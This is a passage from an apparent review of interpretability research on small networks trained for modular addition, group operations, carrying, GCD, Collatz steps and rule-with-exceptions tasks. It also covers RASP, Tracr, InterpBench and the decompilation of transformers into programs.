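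The definition of an approximate coset is also permissive. A ReLU neuron that receives a single wave is active on about half of the circle, which for n = 67 can be 33 numbers. Any such neuron responds to an approximate coset by definition, and McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their main theorem easy to prove. The more informative findings are that the neurons carry waves and that the number of frequencies grows slowly.

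### Discs and doughnuts

Several of the same researchers then reexamined the Clock and Pizza networks directly. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, looked at all the neurons that share a frequency as one group. Before applying its ReLU, a neuron in the first layer after the inputs come together receives approximately

cos(2πfa/n + φ) + cos(2πfb/n + ψ)

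where φ and ψ are phases that training sets separately for each neuron. The relationship between the phases determines what the whole group of neurons can represent:

- If φ equals ψ in every neuron, two numbers determine everything the group receives. They are the coordinates of the sum of the two points. Across all pairs they fill a disc, which is the Pizza shape.
- If φ and ψ are unrelated, it takes four numbers, namely both coordinates of both points. Across all pairs they trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

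Clock would produce a circle on which all pairs with the same answer share a point. But this requires multiplying waves, and the formula only adds them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that if neurons follow the formula and the two phases have the same distribution, the result is almost certainly a disc or a torus.

They then downloaded the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the supposed Clock network, two numbers captured more than 99% of the variation within the group of neurons they examined, and the pairs formed a disc like the one in the Pizza network. Its neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close together on the circle, which was supposed to identify a Pizza network.

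Next they trained 703 networks of each of four types to add modulo 59. Both kinds of transformer mostly gave discs, and so did a perceptron that adds the codes for a and b before its first layer. A perceptron that receives the two codes side by side gave a torus. They conclude that Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

This is strong evidence against the claim that uniform and learned attention lead to two separate algorithms. It also shows that the standard example of Clock doesn't add angles before its first layer of neurons. It doesn't refute the circular code, or the scoring formula as an approximate description of the final output, because later steps turn the disc or torus into something close to a circle. It also doesn't rule out building a Clock network by hand.

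The two kinds of transformer aren't identical, either. Some first-layer neurons in the learned-attention networks carried a wave in a + b, so their attention was doing a little multiplication. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recomputed the older tests and found that neither one always separates the two kinds. But their statistics show a very strong difference in gradient symmetricity, which fits poorly with their statement that the two are very close on every measure. The two kinds seem to differ only in degree. The field hasn't fully adopted the newer account, and *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) still cites the split between Clock and Pizza as documented.

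### The same dispute over reorderings

The numbers 0 to n−1 form a group under addition modulo n. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a member of the set. The bracketing of longer combinations doesn't matter, one member leaves every member it is combined with unchanged, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 ways of reordering five objects also form a group, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

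*A Toy Model of Universality* proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups. The network turns each member x into a matrix ρ(x), a square grid of numbers, and gives each candidate c the score

score(c) = trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c is the right answer. For addition modulo n, the matrices are rotations and the algorithm reduces to Clock. The study examined seven groups, with two architectures and four runs of each, and concluded that every network used this method. However, most groups allow several different sets of matrices, and networks trained on the same group learned different ones.

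In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same architecture and found neurons that test for cosets. They found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number.

Suppose the network needs to know whether object 1 ends up in position 5. The first reordering moves object 1 to an intermediate position, and the second moves the object in one of the intermediate positions to position 5. Object 1 ends up in position 5 exactly when those two intermediate positions are the same. A neuron can check this by adding two numbers. The first is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where the first reordering puts object 1. The second is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on which position the second reordering takes the object from. The sum is zero if the positions match and nonzero otherwise.

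Because ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, an active neuron shows only that object 1 is not in position 5. A partner neuron with the signs reversed is active when the total is negative. Together, the 25 combinations of object and position identify any reordering. The reorderings that put object 1 in position 5 are a coset in the broader sense that applies to all groups.

Stander and colleagues tested this account on 128 networks:

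- Removing the neurons that didn't fit any coset left accuracy unchanged in 126 of them.
- Reversing the sign of both inputs to the neurons changed nothing, while reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero. This is what should happen if the two inputs have to cancel.
- Replacing ReLU with the absolute value kept accuracy at 100% and lowered the loss. The coset account predicts this, since all that matters is whether the total is zero, but the matrix account gives no reason to expect it.

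They also explained why the earlier evidence had looked convincing. The number of cosets that contain both the right answer and a candidate correlates with the matrix score, so the output fits the matrix formula even if the network never multiplies matrices. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later argued in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024) that both accounts were incomplete. In their networks, the matrices shuffle a fixed set of learned vectors, which explains the evidence for both matrices and cosets. They used this account to prove accuracy guarantees for some of the networks.

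The neurons that track an object and a position come close to a rule a person might write: "For each object, find where the first reordering puts it, then find where the second one moves it from there." But every network also had neurons that tracked whether a reordering amounts to an even or odd number of swaps, which isn't part of that rule, and other neurons responded to cosets with no such simple description.

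### Whether they count as the same depends on the level of description

Much of this disagreement comes from comparing networks at different levels. McCracken and colleagues make this point using a scheme associated with the neuroscientist David Marr, which separates the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the physical details of how it carries out the algorithm. For modular addition, the answer changes as the description becomes more detailed:

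| Level of description | Do accurate networks agree? |
|---|---|
| Outputs | Yes, on every pair |
| Abstract algorithm | Largely: several frequencies, each favoring a set that contains the answer |
| Shape of the first neurons' inputs | Partly: mostly a disc in three architectures and a torus in a fourth |
| Choice of frequencies | No: they vary even between runs of one architecture |

Agreement between networks is easier to find when their mechanisms are described more abstractly, so it is informative only if the description rules something out. The approximate coset account rules out a lookup table and a network that computes the ordinary sum, then subtracts n if the sum is at least n.

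Even a measurement on a single network can depend on the description researchers choose. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) counts the independent ways in which small changes to a network's weights can alter its outputs. For a perfectly accurate network trained modulo 7, the count was 294 when the researchers allowed any change and 6 when they allowed only changes of a form they had specified in advance. Untrained networks gave the same counts, so neither number reflects anything the network learned.

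The abstract algorithm partly resembles a specification made of conjuncts. For n = 91, the specification could be "the answer leaves the same remainder as a + b when divided by 7, and the same remainder as a + b when divided by 13". A network that used only frequencies 7 and 13 could have a part for each conjunct. But real networks mostly use approximate sets, and they add up scores instead of requiring every condition to hold. He and colleagues describe this summing as majority voting, in which the errors of individual neurons cancel out.

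Few people would write the rule this way, and a specification written for one network's frequencies usually wouldn't fit another network. An engineer who knows the abstract algorithm knows what kind of parts to look for, but still has to find them in each network separately.

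## Arithmetic rules that are written as cases

Networks that learn modular addition don't use the two cases in its written specification, but they receive each number only as a symbol with no internal structure. In other experiments, researchers write numbers as digits or describe objects by their features, so the input contains the information that the cases depend on. Networks in these experiments do learn cases, though often not the ones a person would write down.

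### Addition with carries

The method taught in schools adds two numbers column by column, starting from the right. Each column has two cases:

- If the total is less than 10, write it down and carry nothing.
- Otherwise, write down the total minus 10 and carry 1 to the next column.

For 555 + 448, the units column gives 13, so we write 3 and carry 1. The tens column gives 5 + 4 = 9, and the carried 1 makes it 10, so we write 0 and carry 1 again. The same happens in the hundreds column, so the answer is 1003. If the units column had been 5 + 4, no column would have carried and the answer would have been 999. The first digit of the answer can therefore depend on the last column, through what researchers call a cascading carry.

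This is awkward for a transformer that writes its answer from left to right, because it has to output the 1 in 1003 first. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, studied a network that adds five-digit numbers with a single attention layer of three heads. They divided the task into five subtasks:

- **Base Add** adds the two digits in a column and keeps only the last digit of the result.
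- **Make Carry 1** checks whether the two digits add up to 10 or more.
- **Make Sum 9** checks whether they add up to exactly 9, in which case the column carries only if it receives a carry.
- **Use Carry 1** adds the carry from the column to the right.
- **Use Sum 9** passes a carry through a column that sums to 9.

According to Quirke and Barez, the network looks at three columns to produce each middle digit of the answer. One head does Base Add on the digit's own column. Another determines whether the next column to the right carries, sums to 9 or does neither, and the third checks whether the column after that carries. Ablating the Base Add head raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08. Quirke and Barez propose that the layer of neurons after the heads stores the right digit for each of the 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 possible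 combinations of the heads' results, but they didn't test this.

Their account also predicts that the network will fail on sums like 445 + 555 = 1000, where the carry starts in the units column and passes through the tens and hundreds. A network that uses only three columns to compute the thousands digit doesn't use the units column, so it should miss the carry. The network did do badly on such sums, which is good evidence for the account.

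### Carries that cross many columns

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained larger networks that handle long cascades. Their algorithm replaces the yes-or-no carry with three values. A column definitely carries if its digits add up to 10 or more, definitely doesn't if they add up to 8 or less, and is uncertain if they add up to 9. An uncertain column takes its value from the column to its right:

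| Column of 555 + 448 | Digits | Carry on its own | Carry after looking right | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 5 + 4 | uncertain | 1 | 0 |
| Tens | 5 + 4 | uncertain | 1 | 0 |
| Units | 5 + 8 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The leading 1 is the carry from the hundreds column. This method gives the same answers as the one taught in school, but a network can start on it while reading the numbers from left to right.

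Subtraction works similarly. A column definitely borrows if its top digit is smaller than its bottom digit, definitely doesn't if it is larger, and may or may not borrow if the two are equal. But subtraction has a case split that addition lacks, because the answer can be negative. The algorithm computes both differences for each column, top minus bottom and bottom minus top, and uses the sign of the answer to choose between them.

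Quirke and colleagues trained 46 networks to add, subtract, or do both with numbers of up to 15 digits. Long cascades are rare in random sums, so the researchers altered 60% of the training examples to include more of them and other hard cases. Twenty-nine of the networks made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions, but only two of the seven subtraction-only networks were that accurate.

They tested whether the accurate networks follow the algorithm in several ways:

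- An automated search covered the 27 accurate networks that can add. In every one, it found components for each subtask, in an order that the algorithm allows. Ablations checked what the components do.
- In a five-digit network, they kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the outputs of the rest with averages. The network retained 94% of its original accuracy, or 62% with a harsher kind of replacement. Keeping 48 random components retained none of it.
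- In four networks, they ran interchange interventions that changed only the carry on which a digit depended. That digit changed as predicted, while swaps between inputs with the same carry had no such effect.

These networks come much closer to mirroring the specification than the modular addition networks do. They represent the digit sums and the carries internally, and they add the carry to the digit sum, as the specification does.

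The parts are harder to disturb separately because several heads usually deliver the same carry. Removing one of them changes little, so ablating components one at a time can miss the whole group. This happened in a network that adds and subtracts six-digit numbers. Keeping only the components researchers had identified preserved about half of its accuracy on subtractions with positive answers and 37% on those with negative answers. Restoring about ten overlooked heads brought both to at least 94%.

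The cases also share components. In networks that started from the weights of an addition network, a component that had computed digit sums typically learned to compute both kinds of difference too. A later step selects the result that fits the question. Removing the components for subtraction would therefore probably also damage addition.

### How far the framework shaped the findings

Carrying is the strongest case for mirroring in arithmetic, so it matters whether the researchers found the school method's parts because they were looking for them. Quirke and Barez wrote down their subtasks before analyzing the network. They also tried two, three and four attention heads. All three versions worked, and they chose three heads because that version was easiest to interpret. With two heads, one seemed to handle several subtasks. With four, two attended to the same columns and seemed to share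 a subtask. The subtasks therefore match the heads neatly partly because the researchers chose a network where they did. But that choice doesn't explain why the network failed on the cascades that their account predicted it would miss.

Quirke and colleagues say that their newer algorithm came from the analysis rather than from a guess made in advance, and that they discarded earlier accounts that failed their tests. But they took the definitions of the digit sum and the simple carry from the 2023 study, and their automated search looked only for components that fit the named subtasks, so it can't rule out other descriptions that fit equally well. The test with 48 components is more convincing because it shows that the network can do most of its arithmetic without the others.

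Some of the measurements also fit the algorithm imperfectly. In the algorithm, each column has three possible values, and the network has worked out every carry by the time it reads the equals sign. Plots of the activations show three clusters, but the swap experiments pointed to a yes-or-no carry in each column. The final carries also appeared two or three tokens late, when the network was about to use them. There is strong evidence that digit sums and carries are separate parts, but weaker evidence that the network handles uncertain columns exactly as the algorithm does.

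*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) supports the broader conclusion with a different design. Kruthoff trained small transformers on three-digit sums below 1,000. These networks see the whole question and produce all the digits of the answer at once, so they don't have to work from left to right. Two-layer networks reached perfect accuracy. The first layer adds the digits in each column and separates totals of 10 or more from smaller ones. The second layer's attention heads determine which columns need a carried 1, and the neurons after them add it.

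Kruthoff ablated the most important head of the second layer, which he calls the decision head, and separately all the neurons that follow the attention heads in that layer. The effects on the hundreds digit, averaged over six networks, were:

| Type of sum | No decision head: right | No decision head: off by one | No final neurons: right | No final neurons: off by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carries | 52% | 48% | 90% | 10% |
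| Carry into the tens only | 58% | 42% | 89% | 11% |
| Carry into the hundreds only | 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

Without the final neurons, the networks usually fail to add the carried 1 but make few other mistakes. Without the decision head, they always add the 1 when it is needed but often add it when it isn't. The networks therefore have one part that detects which case applies and another that acts on it, as in the rule "if the column to the right carries, add 1".

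The separation isn't always this clean. With some other training settings, removing all the final neurons damaged every type of sum, and Kruthoff had to pick out the neurons involved in carrying. One-layer networks never grouped sums by whether a carry was needed, and they didn't reach perfect accuracy. Even the two-layer networks didn't learn a general method. Those trained on three-digit sums got only 10–15% of six-digit sums right, although adding 100 six-digit sums to the training set brought them close to perfect.

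### Greatest common divisors

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both. The standard way to find it is Euclid's algorithm, which has two cases:

- If the smaller number divides the larger one, output the smaller number.
- Otherwise, replace the larger number with the remainder from dividing it by the smaller one, and start again.

For 45 and 30, the remainder is 15. Since 15 divides 30, the GCD is 15.

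Charton (2023), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, trained four-layer transformers on random pairs of numbers up to a million. He wrote the numbers in different bases. The base is the number of different digits a notation uses, so everyday numbers are in base 10 and binary numbers are in base 2. Three rules describe almost everything these networks output, including their mistakes:

1. All pairs with the same GCD get the same answer.
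2. The GCDs that the network gets right are products of primes that divide the base. In base 10, they are the products of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25.
3. For any other GCD, the answer is the largest number on that list that divides it.

The GCD of 45 and 30 is 15. In base 10, the largest number on the list that divides 15 is 5, so the network outputs 5. For 14 and 21, whose GCD is 7, it outputs 1. For 160 and 120, it outputs the correct GCD, 40, which is on the list because 40 = 8 × 5.

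The learned cases follow the divisors of the base because a number's last digits show whether those divisors divide it. In base 10, a number is a multiple of 5 exactly when it ends in 0 or 5, and a multiple of 4 exactly when its last two digits form a multiple of 4. Testing for divisibility by 3 or 7 requires all the digits. In base 30, the last digit is enough to test for divisibility by 3, and networks trained in that base learned GCDs of 3, 9 and 27. Euclid's algorithm works the same way in every base, so it would not explain why a network succeeds on a GCD of 8 but fails on 7.

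Charton drew these conclusions from the networks' outputs alone, but the systematic mistakes are enough to rule out Euclid's algorithm. Such mistakes are easy to overlook in an overall score. The base-10 network got 84.7% of random pairs right even though it could identify only 13 of the GCDs from 1 to 100, because about 61% of random pairs have a GCD of 1 and large GCDs are rare. Accuracy was 61.8% in base 11, which is prime, and 96.8% in base 420, which has many small divisors. Network size made almost no difference. In base 30, a tiny one-layer network reached 93.3% and a 24-layer network with 714 million weights reached 93.4%.

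The networks learned their cases in sudden steps. In base 30, the network soon got 17 of the first 100 GCDs right. It learned 25, 50, 75 and 100 around epoch 50 (an epoch here is 300,000 examples), 8, 24, 40 and 72 around epoch 220, and 27 and 54 around epoch 660. Each step added one power of a prime and its products with GCDs the network had already learned.

Some networks that used large bases eventually learned primes that don't divide the base. In base 1,000, one network made no visible progress for 100 epochs. Its accuracy on pairs with a GCD of 3 then rose from 0.2% to 93% within five epochs, and it later learned GCDs that are multiples of 3. Charton compares this to a sieve because each new prime splits every existing group of inputs into pairs whose GCD is a multiple of that prime and pairs whose GCD isn't.

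The training data also affected which cases the networks learned. When Charton included as many one-digit numbers as six-digit ones, the base-10 network got 48 of the first 100 GCDs right instead of 13. When large GCDs were also made more common, the best networks, which used larger bases, got 91 right.

When all GCDs were equally common in the training data, the base-10 network still grouped its inputs by the same divisors, but its answer for each group kept changing. At one point it answered 1 for every pair whose GCD was divisible by neither 2 nor 5. One epoch later it answered 19 for about half of those pairs and 11 for most of the others, and an epoch after that it answered 73 for all of them. Its accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% and then 4%. A network can therefore keep its division into cases while almost all its answers become wrong. In ordinary training data, the smallest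 GCD in each group is also the most common, which keeps the answer stable.

### Collatz steps

Another rule with two cases comes from the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about what happens when the rule is repeated:

- If a number is even, halve it.
- If it is odd, multiply it by 3, add 1, and halve the result.

Starting from 7, the rule gives 11, 17, 26 and 13. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained transformers to do several of these steps at once. Given an odd number, the network had to apply the odd case until it reached an even number, then halve until it reached an odd one. For 7, that means three odd steps and one halving, and the answer is 13. A programmer would write this as two loops. If the first loop runs k times and the second runs h times, the answer is

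((3/2)^k · (n + 1) − 1) / 2^h

If n = 7, then k = 3 and h = 1, so the formula gives (27 − 1) / 2 = 13. The arithmetic is simple once k and h are known, and Charton and Narayanan proved that the last binary digits of n determine both. For example, k is the number of 1s at the end of n in binary, so k = 3 for 7, which is 111.

They trained one network for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million examples each. Accuracy was 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32, but 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3. Nearly all the even bases reached at least 88%, while most of the odd ones stayed below 80%. Yet all the networks learned the same groups of inputs in the same order:

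| Binary endings learned | Examples | Loop lengths (k, h) | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 9 → 7 | (1,1) | 25% |
| 1011 | 11 → 13 | (2,1) | 37.5% |
| 1101 and 00111 | 13 → 5 and 7 → 13 | (1,2) and (3,1) | 56% |
| 00101, 10011 and 101111 | 5 → 1, 19 → 11 and 47 → 121 | (1,3), (2,2) and (4,1) | 72% |

The base-3 network learned only the endings in the first row, and the base-11 network learned only those in the first two. Accuracy was above 95% on the endings a network had learned and below 1% on the others. The order of learning roughly follows how common the endings are, since each additional pass through either loop halves the number of inputs that need it.

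Even bases have an advantage because the last digit determines part of the binary ending. In base 32, it determines the last five binary digits. In an odd base, the ending depends on every digit, and nobody knows how the networks compute it. They don't seem to convert the whole number to binary first. When Charton and Narayanan trained 108 networks only to convert numbers between bases, just eight reached 98% accuracy, all in easy cases where one base is a multiple of the other.

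More than 90% of the mistakes were correct calculations with the wrong loop lengths. The base-27 network, for instance, can handle up to three halvings after a single odd step. The number 53 needs one odd step, to 80, and then four halvings, to 5. A network that stops after three halvings outputs 10, twice the right answer. In odd bases, about 70% of the mistakes were the right answer multiplied by 2, 4 or another small power of 2. A quarter of the base-27 network's outputs were even, although its training data contained no even answers. When an input needed more odd steps than a network could handle, the network usually applied the formula with the largest k it had learned and a single halving.

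Charton and Narayanan conclude that the hard part is the control structure, which determines which steps of a program run and how many times. The specification has two cases and an instruction to repeat them. The networks instead learn a separate case for each combination of loop lengths, and they never learn to repeat a step as often as the input requires. Even the base-24 network failed on every input that needed 11 or more odd steps, but it could still score 99.7% because only about one odd number in a thousand needs that many.

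Networks trained to output only the two loop lengths, that is, the control structure without the arithmetic, did worse in most bases than networks trained on the full task. In odd bases they always answered "1 and 1", which is right for 25% of inputs. Charton and Narayanan suggest that training gets stuck on this answer because it gets at least one of the two lengths right for 75% of inputs.

The outputs don't show how the networks organize the calculation internally. A network could estimate k and h and put them into one shared formula, or it could have a separate mechanism for each combination of k and h. Charton and Narayanan lean toward a shared formula, because a network becomes accurate on a whole new group of inputs at once, but they did not examine activations.

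### A rule with exceptions

Specifications often state a general rule and then list exceptions to it. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of training examples affects how a network learns such a rule. The task was to sort eight cartoon bugs into "good" and "bad". The bugs differed in their wings, body pattern and antennae, with two options for each. One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong answer for the other two.

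They trained 207 networks, each with 32 hidden neurons. Every network saw the same 240 examples, in the same order, as one human participant in a parallel experiment. On average, a quarter of the examples were exceptions, but their timing differed. At the end of training, the researchers checked which strategy best matched each network's answers:

| Timing of the exceptions | Rule plus exceptions | Rule alone |
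|---|---|---|
| Rising from 0% to 50% of examples | 51.4% | 19.4% |
| Constant at 25% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Falling from 50% to 0% | 29.2% | 58.3% |

The remaining networks answered at random or followed some other pattern. The order of the examples therefore changed which cases the networks learned, even though the task and the overall mix of examples were the same. The conditions ranked the same way for people, with 65.3%, 44.4% and 19.4% learning the rule plus its exceptions.

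The percentages are rough because Rubruck and colleagues inferred each network's strategy from only 16 answers, after replacing 30% of the answers with coin flips to imitate human lapses. They may therefore have missed some networks that had learned the exceptions.

The last examples a network saw also had a large effect. When the researchers gave every network 48 more examples with the usual share of exceptions, the networks that had seen exceptions mainly at the start no longer did worse on exceptions than the networks with a constant share. The networks that had started with the rule kept an advantage of about 4 percentage points on exceptions, down from about 6. Starting with the rule therefore helps modestly, and most of the harm from the reverse order came from forgetting.

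After the first 48 examples, the hidden neurons' activations for all eight bugs lay almost entirely along one direction, which encoded the rule, and the exceptions were on the wrong side. Every network trained with a constant share of exceptions applied the rule to them at some point in the first half of training, and so scored below chance on them. Later, the two exceptions moved apart along a second direction. They moved further apart in networks that had started with the rule than in the others, while the separation along the rule's direction was about the same in both groups. The networks seem to have one internal part for the rule and another for the exceptions, but Rubruck and colleagues did not ablate either direction to see whether the other would still work.

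## Transformers compiled from programs, and programs recovered from transformers

In the arithmetic experiments, researchers described a network's mechanism in words or formulas and then tested the description. A program is a more demanding description, because a computer can run it and compare its answers with the network's. Some researchers translate programs into network weights, and others try to extract programs from trained networks.

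### A programming language for transformers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a small programming language called RASP, whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP program receives a sequence of tokens and their positions, counted from 0. It has three main kinds of operation:

- **Elementwise operations** compute a new value at each position from the values already there, such as adding 1 or checking whether the token is "x". They correspond to the transformer's layers of neurons.
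- **Select** compares every position with every other position and marks the pairs that meet a condition. It corresponds to the attention pattern of one head.
- **Aggregate** gives each position the average of the values at the positions it selected. If it selected only one, the value is simply copied. This corresponds to the head moving information.

Two lines are enough to reverse a string:

```
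flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For "cat", the length is 3. Position 0 of the output selects position 3 − 0 − 1 = 2, which holds "t". Position 1 selects itself, and position 2 selects position 0, so the output is "tac".

The program also needs the string's length, which isn't part of the input. It computes this by writing 1 at position 0 and 0 everywhere else, averaging over all positions to get 1/3, and inverting the result. That takes one round of attention, and flipping the string takes another, so the program needs a transformer with two layers. RASP has no loops that run for as long as the input requires, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

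A programmer can write conjuncts in RASP with an ordinary "and", but the program may still group them differently from the specification. Suppose the specification is "the round brackets balance and the curly brackets balance". Brackets of one kind balance if the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones at any point and the two totals are equal at the end. The program by Weiss and colleagues keeps a running balance for each kind, then checks whether either balance ever fell below zero and whether both are zero at the end. The program is correct and easy to read, but it doesn't have a part for each conjunct, since no variable records whether the round brackets balance on their own.

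### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, present a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights without any training. One of their examples computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr compiles such a program as follows:

1. It draws the program as a graph with one node per operation, and lists the values that each operation could produce.
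2. It translates each node separately. Elementwise operations become neurons that work as a lookup table or approximate a function, and each pair of select and aggregate becomes an attention head.
3. It assigns these components to layers so that each one comes after the components it depends on.
4. It gives every variable its own subspace, meaning a set of slots in the list of activations that no other variable uses in any layer.
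5. It writes out the weight matrices.

For the "x" program, the list of activations at each position has 14 slots. Twelve describe the input, one records whether the token is "x", and one holds the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". A layer of neurons writes 1 or 0 into the "x" slot, and an attention head then averages that slot over the positions so far. An experimenter can overwrite one variable directly without overwriting any other.

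Compiled networks prove that a transformer can mirror a specification, as long as the program does. They can't prove that training produces such weights, because nobody trained them. Lindner and colleagues say only that a network could learn weights like these in principle, and they list several ways in which compiled networks are unlike trained ones:

- RASP selects a position or doesn't, and its outputs are exact. Language models output probabilities, and their components often just make some tokens more or less likely.
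- Tracr reserves a variable's slots in every layer, even if the program uses the variable only once. Trained networks probably reuse the same slots for several things.
- People designed the building blocks by hand, and each variable lines up with its own slots. This makes compiled networks unusually easy to read.

They therefore recommend requiring interpretability methods, at minimum, to succeed on compiled networks. They also expect nobody will ever compile a full language model.

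The compiler also shows that attention handles "and" more easily than "or". Suppose a head should select positions that meet two conditions, and each condition met adds 1 to a position's attention score. Positions that meet both score 2, and the others score 1 or 0. If the weights magnify these differences enough, nearly all the attention goes to the positions that score 2, as "and" requires. For "or", positions that score 1 and 2 should receive equal attention, but the same magnification leaves almost none for those that score 1. Lindner and colleagues prove that no other choice of weights for a single head solves this in general. A network can first combine the relevant variables into one larger variable and test that, but it then has no separate test for each condition. Tracr doesn't support combined conditions in a selection, so the programmer has to rewrite them this way.

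Lindner and colleagues also made compiled networks more compact with a small amount of training. They froze all the compiled weights and trained only a matrix that squeezes the list of activations into fewer slots. They trained it both to produce correct answers and to match the original network at every layer. The "x" program worked as well with 6 slots as with 14.

The result was different for a program that sorts numbers by counting how many are smaller than each one, which gives that number's place in the sorted list, and then moving it there. After compression, the network was almost perfectly accurate, but its layers no longer matched the original's. The original had a separate slot for each possible place, while the compressed network seemed to store the place as the size of a single number. It probably still computed the same variable, so it may have kept the program's structure.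 But even training that explicitly rewarded agreement with the program changed how the network represented one of the program's parts.

### Training networks to follow a program

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) is a more realistic set of 86 transformers with known mechanisms. They trained each network to follow either one of 85 compiled programs or a circuit that other researchers had found in a language model. They didn't use compiled weights directly because most of those are zero.

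The training combined three goals. The network had to give the right answers. It had to respond to interchange interventions as the program would, so that swapping a component's value had the same effect as swapping the corresponding variable. Swapping any component that corresponded to nothing in the program also had to leave the answer unchanged. Without the third goal, some of those components still influenced the answers, even though the network was accurate and the matched components behaved correctly.

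Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 networks in their main evaluation until all of them passed every swap of both kinds on held-out inputs. The weights also looked much more like those of ordinary networks. So gradient descent can find weights that mirror a program when the training rewards it, though ordinary training rewards only the answers.

Weiss and colleagues had already trained transformers of the size that their programs require and compared the attention patterns with the programs' selections. For reversing strings, the best network reached 99.99% accuracy. In its second layer, each position attended to its mirror position, exactly as in the line that defines `flip`. But the head in the first layer, which should weight all positions equally to compute the length, gave extra weight to the last position. The network apparently computed the length another way, perhaps from the number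 of the last position. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) describes the result for reversal as only a partial match.

For sorting, by contrast, transformers with a single layer reached 99% accuracy on average, although the program by Weiss and colleagues needs two layers. The transformers' attention was spread fairly evenly over the input. Weiss and colleagues infer that these networks count how often each symbol occurs, which is enough to sort the string when there are few symbols. For example, "caba" contains two a's, one b and one c, so the sorted string is "aabc".

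When Weiss and colleagues added a reward for matching the program's attention patterns, networks learned those patterns on three harder tasks, including sorting, with more than 99% accuracy. A transformer with enough layers for the program can therefore apparently learn the program's sorting method when trained to do so. However, all these comparisons rely on inspecting attention patterns, and they didn't intervene on the networks to test what the patterns do.

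### Recovering a program from a trained transformer

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked in the opposite direction, training small transformers in the ordinary way and then trying to extract a RASP program from each. They used 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. For the languages, the network read a valid string and, at each step, had to list the symbols that could come next. The training inputs had at most 50 tokens. Networks that also handled inputs of up to 150 tokens showed length generalization, meaning they performed correctly on inputs longer than any seen in training.

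The extraction starts with an exact translation. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the activations at a position instead of replacing them, so the activations are a sum. Each term has a history, such as "the token, moved by a head in layer 1 and then by a head in layer 3", and the translation gives each history its own variable.

An attention score multiplies two of these sums, so it splits into one product for each pair of terms. In the first layer, each sum has one term for the token and one for its position, so each head has four products. The complete program for a network with one layer and one head has 13 lines. It uses a dialect of RASP in which select returns a score instead of yes or no, and aggregate computes a weighted average.

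Layer normalization, which transformers usually apply, doesn't fit this scheme. It divides the activations at a position by their spread, which depends on all the terms at once, so a term's effect depends on the others. Huang and colleagues replace the spread with a constant, which makes the operation linear, and check whether the network still gives the same answers. They call this the linear layer norm assumption. They prove that if it holds exactly, the program computes the same outputs as the network for every input, but in practice they accept an approximation.

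The translation is far too long to read, because the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of layers. The next steps shorten it:

1. **Pruning.** An optimization procedure switches off as many connections as possible and replaces each with a learned constant, while keeping the outputs close to the original network's. It removes connections in groups first, so it never has to write out the full program.
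2. **Simplifying.** The method then tries to replace the remaining matrices and neurons with standard operations from a library, such as "select the previous position" or "keep only the largest entry". Where nothing in the library fits, a person has to inspect the numbers.

An extraction counts as successful if, for at least 90% of inputs, the program matches every prediction the network makes. This criterion measures agreement with the network, including its mistakes, rather than accuracy on the task. Huang and colleagues select the shortest program that meets it.

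The largest reduction came from a task that asks for the most frequent letter in a string. One network was trained with a single layer and another with four. The single-layer network translated into a program of 56 lines and the four-layer network into one of 16,201,616 lines, but pruning reduced both to the same three lines. The pruned program averages the tokens seen so far to get each letter's share, uses those shares as scores, and outputs the letter with the highest score.

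Across all the tasks, successful extraction went along with length generalization:

| Type of task | Networks that generalized to longer inputs | Networks that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8, all decompiled | 3, none decompiled |
| Formal languages | 14, of which 9 decompiled | 3, none decompiled |

These counts use the network that generalized best on each task. The three algorithmic failures were copying strings with repeated symbols, adding binary numbers, and determining whether a string contains an even number of 1s. The binary addition network got only half its sums right at the lengths it was trained on, so it never learned the task properly.

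Generalization and decompilability are less closely linked when several networks are trained on one task from different random starting weights. All ten networks trained to copy strings in which no pair of neighboring symbols repeats generalized, but only seven could be decompiled. On a task that interleaves three strings, two networks could be decompiled although none of the ten generalized. The programs extracted from different networks were often similar, and all ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter yielded the same program.

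### Short programs and longer inputs

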